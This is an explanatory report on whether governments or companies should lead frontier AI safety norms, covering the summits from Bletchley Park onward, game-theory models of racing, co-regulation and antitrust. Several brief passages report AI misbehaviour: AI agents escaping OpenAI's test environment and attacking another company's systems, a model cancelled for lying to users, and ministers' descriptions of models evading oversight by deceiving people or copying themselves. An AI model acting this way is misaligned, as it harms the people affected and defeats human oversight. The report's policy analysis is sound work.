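# Governments, companies and the setting of frontier AI safety norms at international summits

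## The summits and what setting a safety norm involves

Since November 2023, government leaders, company executives, researchers and campaigners have met at a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). They have largely discussed frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and norms for developing it safely. A norm is a shared expectation of how developers or states should behave, whether or not the law enforces it. No single body can set norms for every developer in every country. Governments make law inside their own borders, while a small number of companies build the models and decide when to release them. People disagree about whether governments or companies should lead, partly because "setting a norm" can mean several different kinds of work.

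### Frontier AI and the first summit

The British government hosted the first summit and had to decide which AI systems it would cover. Its introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. The law firm Allen & Overy gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples. It noted that a government report from the same week left out the image generator DALL·E 3 because it could not perform as wide a range of tasks.

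The definition of a frontier model changes as the technology advances. A chatbot at the frontier in 2023 was well behind it by 2026, so anyone writing a rule for frontier models also has to specify how to identify one in a given year. The UK government was still working out where the frontier lay, and it kept some narrow systems (AI for a single task or a small set of tasks) within scope if they had dangerous capabilities.

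The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, traced the 2023 summit back to November 2022, when much of the public first knowingly encountered advanced AI through ChatGPT. The UK government had more specific reasons for holding it. Developers could not always predict what their models would be able to do, and much more powerful models might soon appear. These would by default be available to a wide range of people, including some who wished to do harm. The government focused the summit on two risks: misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their intentions. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international and domestic processes. The Logic reported that Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, acknowledged at the summit that there was no consensus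 on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise.

Frontier AI safety is an international issue because a model built in one country can do harm in another. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which states and companies signed three years after the first summit, likewise says that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and effects.

From the start, the agenda covered work for both governments and companies. The UK government's five objectives for the meeting included a process for international collaboration, new standards to support governance, and measures that "individual organisations" should take to make frontier AI safer. The government also welcomed voluntary measures, but as an interim step until the technology was better understood.

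### The series so far, and what comes next

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the meeting as the first of its kind. In its closing statement as chair, the government named South Korea and France as the next hosts. The summits have since been roughly yearly, with a longer gap before Geneva.

| Date | Host and place | Official name | Stated aim |
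|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom, Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | To consider the risks of AI, especially at the frontier, and how internationally coordinated action could reduce them |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom, Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | To advance AI safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, Paris | AI Action Summit | To act on public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance |
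| 16–21 February 2026 | India, New Delhi | India AI Impact Summit | To deliver results under three headings: People, Planet and Progress |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland, Geneva | Geneva AI Summit | To promote AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | — | — |

The UK government's announcement states the aim of the Bletchley meeting, and the Government of Canada (2024) gave the Paris dates in a joint declaration with France. Only the first summit has "safety" in its title, though safety is part of one of the two priorities for Geneva. NDTV reported that the Swiss hosts want to establish stable processes for international dialogue and will hold the Geneva summit back-to-back with a United Nations event on practical uses of AI. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives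 the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028.

States and companies dealt with the same questions at other gatherings in 2026:

- G7 leaders' summit, Évian, June: the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) listed coordination on AI safety among the priorities of the French presidency of this group of seven advanced economies.
- United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July: a forum open to all UN member states.
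- United Nations Security Council briefing, New York, 23 September: a meeting of the Council on AI.
- White House accord, Washington, September: a voluntary text between the US president and American technology companies.
- Paris Call, 9 November: a joint text of states and companies at a meeting that, as cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* reported, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together.

The French presidency's Paris Call and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) are the same document under different titles.

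### One rule in several forms

Suppose the participants at a summit agree on a rule that every new model must be tested before release to see whether it gives help with biological weapons. The summits discuss rules close to this one. The same idea can end up in very different documents and institutions.

| Term | Meaning | The invented rule in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A non-binding text that governments adopt at a summit | Ministers "recognise the importance" of testing for biological risks |
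| Voluntary commitment | A public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty of its own | A company pledges to test all its new models |
| Safety framework | A company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them | The policy lists biological weapons, the tests, and the company's response to a bad result |
| Risk threshold | The level of risk or capability above which a developer must add safeguards or stop | The model lets novices complete a set share of the steps that normally need an expert |
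| Technical standard | A written specification precise enough for someone to check whether a developer has met it | A manual gives the tasks, the scoring and the number of trials |
| AI safety institute | A state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its current name | A government laboratory examines the model before release |
| Self-regulation | Rules that an industry writes and polices for itself | A trade association writes the manual and expels members who ignore it |
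| Co-regulation | An arrangement in which industry drafts or carries out rules that the state approves, supervises or enforces | The association writes the manual, and a regulator approves it and fines companies that ignore it |

Political scientists and lawyers can compare such forms by their legalization, which Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, in *The Concept of Legalization*, divided into obligation (how far a rule binds), precision (how exactly it defines the conduct) and delegation (how much authority a third party has to interpret and apply it). These can vary separately. A standards body might write a sixty-page standard for biological testing that nobody has to follow. A parliament might pass a one-line law requiring "adequate testing", which would bind everyone, but a company could claim to have met it with almost any test. A company's safety framework can be very exact and still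 leave the company free to rewrite it next month. Most summit texts impose little obligation. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, for instance, describes the Paris Call as non-binding.

### Five jobs

The biological weapons rule needs more than a text to work. In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) studied voluntary schemes on labour, human rights and the environment. They listed the functions that such schemes share with ordinary regulation: making rules, promoting and implementing them, monitoring, judging compliance and imposing sanctions. A slightly different list of five jobs suits frontier AI: convening, writing the rule, testing models against it, checking compliance and enforcing the rule. Convening is listed separately because so much has happened at summits, and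 testing because examining a model is a specialised technical task.

Convening means bringing the parties together and choosing what they will discuss. For the invented rule, somebody has to put biological weapons on the agenda and invite, say, virologists as well as software engineers. A convener cannot make anyone agree, but it can keep a subject or a critic out. At Bletchley, the UK government chose the two dangers to discuss and limited the event to around 100 participants.

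Most of the hard choices come in writing the rule. Its drafters must decide whether a model is "new" if a developer has only retrained an old one, and whether "release" includes use by the company's own staff. They must also choose a comparison for "help", perhaps what a person could find through a search engine, and set a threshold and a consequence for crossing it. Several existing or proposed bodies could do this work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) starts with the existing standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which have a joint subcommittee on AI. It also cites a proposal that AI safety institutes supply those bodies with technical expertise, and another for a new international organisation that would write standards and monitor compliance. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) treats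 standards bodies as actors with influence of their own, and warns that standards fail when they become rigid, fragmented or captured by narrow interests.

Next, someone has to run the test on a model. Testers might give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets on a harmless task that calls for similar skills. They may also need a version of the model without its usual refusals, since users might later find a way round those. The developer can do all this itself. When outsiders do it before release, it is usually called pre-deployment testing. AI safety institutes exist partly to do such testing, and the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* presents them as a growing international network. Private laboratories and academics can also test models if the developer gives them access.

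Testing a model is different from checking its developer's compliance. A compliance checker has to find out whether the company tested every model, whether it tested the version it later released, and whether it published the bad results along with the good. This requires records, interviews and perhaps a protected channel for employees, but less expertise in biology than testing does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which sets out a path to an international AI agency, puts testing before compliance checks. State institutes first evaluate models and then build a network for joint testing, while governments use the summits to bring their domestic rules closer together. Monitors then compare what companies publish with the regulations and with independent findings. Trial inspections of data centres come last.

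Someone other than the rule's author or the company it covers can do the testing or checking. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) argued that regulation often involves three parties: a regulator, a target, and an intermediary that may supply expertise, help with implementation or monitor behaviour. An audit firm is a familiar example. For the biological weapons rule, the intermediary could be a laboratory that a government accredits and a developer pays, though being paid by the developer could compromise the laboratory's independence.

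Enforcing a norm means attaching consequences to breaking it. A state can fine a company, block a release or open the way to lawsuits. Private groups cannot make binding law, but Abbott and Snidal pointed out that pressure from campaigners, customers and industry associations can make a legally voluntary norm mandatory in practice. Compliance can also bring rewards. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, firms that can show they meet recognised standards get easier access to foreign markets and less exposure to liability. Abbott and Snidal nevertheless judged such market and public pressures to be weaker and more uncertain than state action.

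How much enforcement a rule needs depends on firms' incentives to follow it. Abbott and Snidal distinguished coordination problems from prisoner's dilemmas. In a coordination problem, each firm gains by doing what the others do, as with a common plug or file format, and the incentive to join grows as more firms join. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all firms took a burdensome step, yet each firm does better by skipping it, whatever the others do. The invented rule contains some of both. Developers might adopt a common format for reporting test results, but they would have reason to skip a six-week delay for biological testing if a rival could use those weeks to release first. The record of technical standards bodies on plugs and file formats is therefore weak evidence that companies would keep to a burdensome safety rule without outside pressure.

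### Who leads depends on the job

When the jobs are separated, a single rule can have five different leaders. A government might convene the meeting, engineers from several companies might write the manual through a standards body, a state institute might run the tests, an audit firm might check the companies' records, and a national regulator might impose the fines. Or the companies might convene themselves, write the rule and test in-house, while journalists and academics check what they can and large customers threaten to take their business elsewhere. Many mixtures of these arrangements are possible, and the mixture can change over time, for example when a parliament turns a company promise into law.

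Abbott and Snidal drew a "governance triangle" with states, firms and non-governmental organisations at its corners, and placed each scheme according to how much say each group had in running it. They conceded that a single point was only an approximation, because groups play different roles in different parts of a scheme and at different stages. The Paris Call also divides roles among groups. In the text that the Dutch government published, national authorities establish or recognise safety standards, independent third parties carry out evaluations, and developers disclose what they know about their models.

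The jobs also depend on one another. A regulator with the power to fine can do little if a rule is too vague for anyone to prove a breach, and a state institute can test only the version of a model that the developer provides.

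## The arguments for government leadership and for company leadership

Governments and companies need each other for most of the five jobs, so the dispute about leadership is largely about who decides when they disagree. Suppose a test gives some evidence, but not proof, that a new model helps novices make a pathogen. The developer wants to release the model on Monday, and an official wants six more weeks of testing. There are serious arguments for giving either of them the final decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes some of the arguments on both sides, and his company has a financial stake in the answer.

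### The case for governments

The argument from democratic legitimacy is that governments should write the rules for a technology that affects everyone, because people who live under a rule should be able to replace whoever writes it, and voters can replace a government but not a company's board. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a version of this argument in September 2026. He objected to a small group of companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules for such a consequential technology, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

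But voters elect only their own government. An American or Chinese rule for frontier models would affect people in Kenya or Peru who have no vote in either country. Wider summits would help but might get less done. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the meetings into two tracks. In one, the leading companies and the countries with significant AI capabilities would discuss the governance of advanced AI. In the other, a broader set of countries would discuss its public benefits. Most of the world's voters would then have no representative in the track that dealt with safety norms. The legitimacy argument is therefore stronger for governments acting together than for the few that host the leading developers.

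Harm to third parties provides a more economic argument for government leadership. A developer collects the revenue from an early release but may pay for only part of any damage. The people who bear the rest have no contract with the developer, so they cannot insist on more care. A developer that follows its own interest will therefore spend too little on safety, and the state should make it spend more. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

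Courts can make a developer pay for damage without officials writing safety norms in advance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying that existing American laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. But liability deters less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, or when victims cannot trace it to a particular model. Liability and safety laws can also work together. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants new safety laws but would still hold companies that comply with them liable for harm caused by carelessness.

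A company that tests its own model also has a conflict of interest, because a bad result can stop a launch. Nobody should judge a case in which they have a stake, so an outsider should decide whether the model is safe enough. One of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep AI free of risk, and called for regulation in advance.

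Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has argued the opposite, that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). OpenAI gave him an example in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was good at lying to users. The decision was expensive, but OpenAI made it during a month of public alarm about AI. Governments have conflicts of interest too. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a British government that wants economic growth and better public services from AI while also trying to limit the risks.

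Secret information matters most for assessing weapons risks. To judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker, a tester has to know what attackers can already do and which step is holding them back. Intelligence and weapons agencies hold much of this knowledge and cannot publish it, so governments should set the risk thresholds in these fields. Anthropic accepted the premise in 2025 when it explained its work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, saying that nuclear information is so sensitive that a private company would find the risks hard to assess alone. But companies also have secret information, including records of how people try to misuse their models, and outsiders would struggle to challenge a threshold based on classified evidence. The argument makes a good case for joint testing on weapons but has little bearing on other questions, such as how a company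 should protect whistleblowers.

Governments can also enforce rules against companies that do not want them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to Amodei's plan, quotes him as saying that regulation is the most effective way to slow development because it covers developers who would not cooperate voluntarily. Soon afterwards, Amodei's own company, Anthropic, decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI safety institute for testing before release, Fladgate reported, and Britain's voluntary system left it free to do so. The main weakness in the enforcement argument is that a government's power is largely confined to its own territory, while developers compete across borders.

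### A race between two developers

In a passage of its February 2026 safety framework that Futurism quoted, Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

A small example shows why. Two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model and must choose whether to test it for safety. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that developer, counting revenue, reputation and its own losses from accidents.

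| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 8 |
| **A skips** | A gets 8, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 8 by skipping, because it then reaches customers first. If B skips, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. A does better by skipping in either case, and so does B. So both skip and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Abbott and Snidal had in mind. The table leaves out the public, which may lose far more than either developer when nobody tests.

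Suppose a regulator fines developers that skip testing. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. Skipping gains a developer 2 when its rival tests (8 − 6) and 1 when its rival skips (4 − 3), so an expected penalty above 2 makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. With an expected penalty between 1 and 2, one developer would test and the other would skip. If the regulator detects one skipped test in four, the fine must exceed 8, the lone skipper's whole payoff, because 25% of 8 is 2. If it detects half of them, a fine above 4 is enough, so better inspection allows lower fines.

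Next, let only A's country impose the fine. Say it is 12, with a 25% chance of detection, for an expected penalty of 3. A now tests whatever B does. B faces no fine, so it skips and gets 8 while A gets 3. Before the law they had 4 each. The law has cost A 1 and given B 4, and there is still an untested model on the market. David Sacks, a technology investor, made this objection to an American regulator. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he is quoted as saying that an agency would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. (The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences, notorious for its queues.)

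If each government cares mainly about its own developer, the two governments are in the same position as the companies. Each would like both countries to impose the fine, but does better by leaving it to the other. An international agreement is an attempt to get them to act together. A country with a large market could also refuse to let anyone sell an untested model there, which would be enough if losing those sales cost B more than 2.

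An agreement also needs some way of catching cheats abroad. The New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. It says a data centre training a more powerful model looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. If the chance of detection is close to zero, no realistic fine will be large enough to deter cheating.

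The same piece describes a more general model of the race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The outcome depends on the gap between the two players, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and doubt about whether there is a prize at all. For some values both sides pause, and for others both race. In between, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. The columnist reports that this last situation ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, rather than when it runs short of chips. Similarly, in the two-developer example, both developers would test without any fine if they became convinced that skipping tests carried an extra expected loss of 3 from accidents. Shared evidence about the dangers could therefore partly replace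 enforcement.

An industry body might also enforce testing by expelling members that skip tests. Membership might be valuable to developers because members share warnings about attacks or because large customers buy only from members. If the body detects one skipped test in four, membership must be worth more than 8 to each developer for the threat of expulsion to work, the same figure as for the fine. If it detected every skipped test, anything above 2 would be enough. The body must also be willing to carry out the threat, but with only two or three leading developers, expelling one would destroy much of the value of membership for the rest. Expulsion works best when a body has many members and a firm can hardly do business outside it.

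Companies are more likely to sustain a norm on their own if the race has many rounds and each can see what the other did. Each could then threaten to skip every future test if its rival skipped one. A developer that skipped would gain 2 now but lose 2 (6 − 4) in every later round, so the threat works if there is always a better than even chance of another round. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken a step towards this visibility by negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's models, according to Fladgate, though it would cover only models already on sale. The threat fails if a developer believes that one round will settle the race.

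Anthropic's behaviour fits the example fairly well. According to Mynavi News, it is trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait about 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability. A company can accept a longer delay when its rivals have to wait as well.

### The case for companies

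One argument for company leadership is that developers should write the safety rules for frontier models because they know most about how the models behave. A rule written without that knowledge may test for the wrong thing or demand something impossible. This expertise is a good reason to consult companies, but a weaker reason to give them the final decision. Velasco and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, called it crucial to include leading companies because of their role in building advanced AI, but recommended only a place in the core track, or observer status if membership were limited to countries.

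Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further with his idea of a "race to the top". A careful company publishes safety techniques that rivals can copy, and it attracts good staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Norms could spread this way without any official writing them down. He concedes that this approach works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety, and he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

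Outsiders can also acquire much of the developers' knowledge. Amodei himself proposes embedded evaluators, independent specialists with access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They could inspect the training process as well as the finished model. A state would then depend less on the developer's account.

Companies can also act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, and a law can take nearly that long. The British government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier AI development but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, and a parliamentary committee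 was still asking for an AI law in September 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, did not need a vote to postpone the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

However, a company can cancel a delay as quickly as it announced one. A legislature also does not have to write every detail itself. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator that works from broad principles, so that Parliament would decide the aim once and specialists could update the tests. This answers much of the argument from speed, provided that Parliament creates the regulator.

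Another advantage of company leadership is its reach across borders. A company can apply one safety policy to a model wherever people use it, while a national law applies mainly within one country. Companies in rival countries may also agree to things their governments will not. Velasco and colleagues note that developers from North America, Europe, China, other parts of Asia and the Middle East had promised to adopt safety frameworks. But a promise covers only the companies that make it, and they must still obey their own governments. Laws can also influence foreign companies that want customers where those laws apply. Ritchie and colleagues say that the EU has this kind of market power and the UK lacks it.

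A final reason to keep governments from writing safety rules is that they may use the rules for political or national advantage. Governments compete with each other economically and militarily, and one could choose tests that its own developers pass easily or call a political opinion a safety problem. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), a partisan column, warns that an international body could bring foreign restrictions on speech into the United States. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, said that Amodei's plan was meant to preserve American dominance.

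Company leadership would not remove the problem, since the Chinese complaint was about a plan by a company executive. Amodei wants to keep American export controls on China and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Foreign governments will be more likely to trust a test, whoever writes the rules, if it applies equally to every model and their own experts can examine the results.

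### Mixed arrangements

Several proposals try to combine the companies' knowledge with the state's power. One is co-regulation, and the five principles for legislation that Amodei published in November 2026 include elements of it. According to Mynavi News, government bodies or government-approved third parties would test models and audit companies under these principles. Public authorities could then block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.

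Governments can also leave the rules to industry while threatening to legislate if it fails. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed a related idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their model, a regulator starts with persuasion and moves up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence, and most companies cooperate early because they can see the penalties ahead.

The threat of legislation has to be credible. Suppose a new law would leave each of the two developers in the earlier example 5 units worse off. Skipping a test gains a developer up to 2, so the threat deters it only if skipping raises the chance of the law by more than 40 percentage points (40% of 5 is 2). A company may doubt that its own behaviour affects the chance that much, particularly as the law would also apply to the rival that tested. The threat will also lose much of its force if a government repeats it for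 years without acting.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a third arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Private companies would become regulators, under licence from the state. For the biological weapons rule, it might work like this:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a limit on how much a model may improve a novice's chances of making a pathogen.
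2. It licenses several private regulators that can show they have methods for achieving that result.
3. Every frontier developer must buy the services of one of them and follow its rules.
4. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods.
5. The government checks whether they achieve the result, and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

Private regulators could pay for scarce technical staff and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. The government would still make the political decision about how much risk is acceptable. It would also need enough expertise to notice when a private regulator was doing a bad job. That is harder for rare catastrophes than for everyday accidents, because a decade without a pandemic, for example, would not show that the biological tests worked.

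### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The New Indian Express cites the classic statement of the idea, George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which held that industries as a rule acquire their regulation. Capture can happen because officials rely on companies for information and may hope to work for them later. A few companies with billions at stake will also lobby harder than millions of citizens who each have a little to lose.

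Regulatory capture sometimes produces strict rules. A compulsory $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but the entire budget of a $20 million start-up. The American Conservative and The Blaze say that Amodei's plan would protect established companies in this way. According to Mynavi News, his legislative principles would apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier. That would exempt small start-ups, but a newcomer would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders.

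All the arrangements are open to capture, but in different ways. Under pure self-regulation, the industry writes its own rules, and its largest companies may write rules that suit them and hurt smaller ones. Co-regulation is vulnerable at the drafting stage, because an agency with few engineers may approve a text it lacks the expertise to write. Where an arrangement relies on the threat of a law, companies can weaken that threat by lobbying the legislators who would have to pass it.

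In a regulatory market, the developer chooses and pays its own regulator, which may go easy on a valuable customer. Private evaluators raise a similar concern. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture has a strong incentive to please Anthropic, whatever the quality of its work. A public authority could reduce the problem by collecting the fees itself and assigning an evaluator to each developer. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a place in negotiations. Those groups can be captured too, but a company would then have to win over both them and the regulator.

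### Competition law and the safety waiver

Companies that agree to slow AI development together may break the law, even if their intentions are sincere. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements between rivals that restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat a joint promise to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A separate statute on cooperative research gives only partial protection. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised the same problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause.

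The two-developer example shows why competition authorities are wary. An agreement to test raises each company's payoff from 4 to 6, but an agreement to fix prices would also raise their profits. The public gains from real safety tests and loses from price fixing, and an official cannot tell the two kinds of agreement apart by how much the companies want them.

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion and not naming Anthropic, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, "all of my alarm bells go off", The Indian Express reports. The regulation could keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let established companies coordinate. Mondaq reports that he called the combination "moat-digging", a moat being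 a business term for a barrier that protects an established company. A month earlier, in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had described competition between model developers as "pretty ferocious" and cited near-weekly releases as a sign of health, whereas Amodei sees that pace as the danger.

Others doubted that developers needed an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one. Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice, invited developers to bring him specific concerns and referred to a 2014 policy statement under which companies may share technical information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq, the statement is a useful model for only some kinds of cooperation. Two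 developers could probably warn each other about a trick that defeats their safeguards, but an agreement that neither will release a model before April is much closer to the kind of output limit that the law prohibits.

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce poll opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts or say how many it polled. One expert cited the 1978 Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers' ethics code had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court rejected that defence. After that decision, AI developers would find it hard to argue that competition itself is unsafe. Mondaq warns that agency guidance would give them limited comfort, because private parties could still sue.

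The size of the request is disputed. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A law that made every developer wait 60 days would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Competition law therefore leaves companies fairly free to lead on sharing information and testing, but makes it risky for them to agree on delays without government involvement.

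### What the arguments predict

These arguments imply different things about the record since 2023, but some evidence fits both. For example, both sides would expect companies to publish safety frameworks, because publishing one takes little effort and helps a company's reputation. Promises that require a company to give something up are more informative, especially where no law was expected.

| Argument | What the record should show if it is right | What would count against it |
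|---|---|---|
| Democratic legitimacy | The public wants governments to have the final say, and excluded countries object to the rules | The public trusts companies more than governments to set the rules |
| Third-party harm and conflict of interest | Companies keep cheap promises and neglect costly ones | Companies regularly accept costly delays without legal pressure |
| Secret threat information | State testers find weapons risks that developers missed | Private testers find the same risks without state help |
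| Power to enforce | Companies comply better where they face penalties, and weaken their promises when rivals pull ahead | Compliance is as good without penalties |
| Technical knowledge | Companies write more precise thresholds and tests than governments do | State institutes write equally precise ones |
| Speed | Companies set and update rules well before governments act | Companies miss their own deadlines as often as governments do |
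| Reach across borders | Companies from rival countries make and keep the same promises | Company promises divide along national lines |
| National advantage | Governments reject or dilute safety texts because of rivalry | Rival governments sign the same text and act on it |
| Threat of law | Self-regulation improves when a law is likely and slips when the threat fades | Industry standards do not change with the threat |
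| Regulatory capture | Rules that companies helped to write cost newcomers more than established companies | Such rules impose real costs on the companies that helped to write them |

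## What governments signed: the summit declarations

Governments adopted a declaration at each of the first four summits. None is binding, so they differ little in obligation, one of the measures that Abbott, Keohane and colleagues proposed. They differ much more in precision, another of those measures, and in how they divide the work between states and developers.

### Bletchley Park, 2023

Britain convened the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's summary as chair. It kept the meeting small, and the countries that came, including the United States and China, agreed a text on the first day. The UK Government (2023) published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. The countries wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether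 intended or not. They named the two dangers that the British hosts had chosen, misuse and loss of control, and said they were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned disinformation, which the hosts had meant to leave to other forums.

In the text's most direct sentence, the signatories stated that developers have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems" and should meet it through safety testing, evaluations and other measures. They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The text did not require anyone to publish anything in particular, and it provided no way to find out whether a developer had tested a model well, or at all.

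Governments set themselves the tasks of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing their own national policies, which might "differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Those policies would include more transparency from developers, tools for testing models and more expertise within government. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a fairly short document, once in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. The document lists civil society and academics among the groups that need to work together, but assigns them no specific role.

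Of the five jobs, the Bletchley Declaration left testing mainly to developers and rule-writing to national governments, and it assigned checking and enforcement to nobody. Besides catastrophic risks, the signatories wrote about privacy, bias, public services, climate and the gap between rich and poor countries, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024.

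### Seoul, 2024

South Korea and Britain, which co-chaired the next summit, made innovation and inclusivity goals equal to safety. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from a larger group adopted a longer Ministerial Statement the next day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces both, along with an annex on safety science.

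The leaders addressed frontier AI only briefly. They recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy it, took note of the promises companies had made at the same summit, and supported the creation of AI safety institutes. In the annex, they listed ways the institutes might work together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating joint tests.

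The ministers went further and described two kinds of model that could pose severe risks. One could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other could escape human oversight, for instance by bypassing its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted developers or testers to judge these capabilities "without appropriate mitigations", meaning before anyone adds protections.

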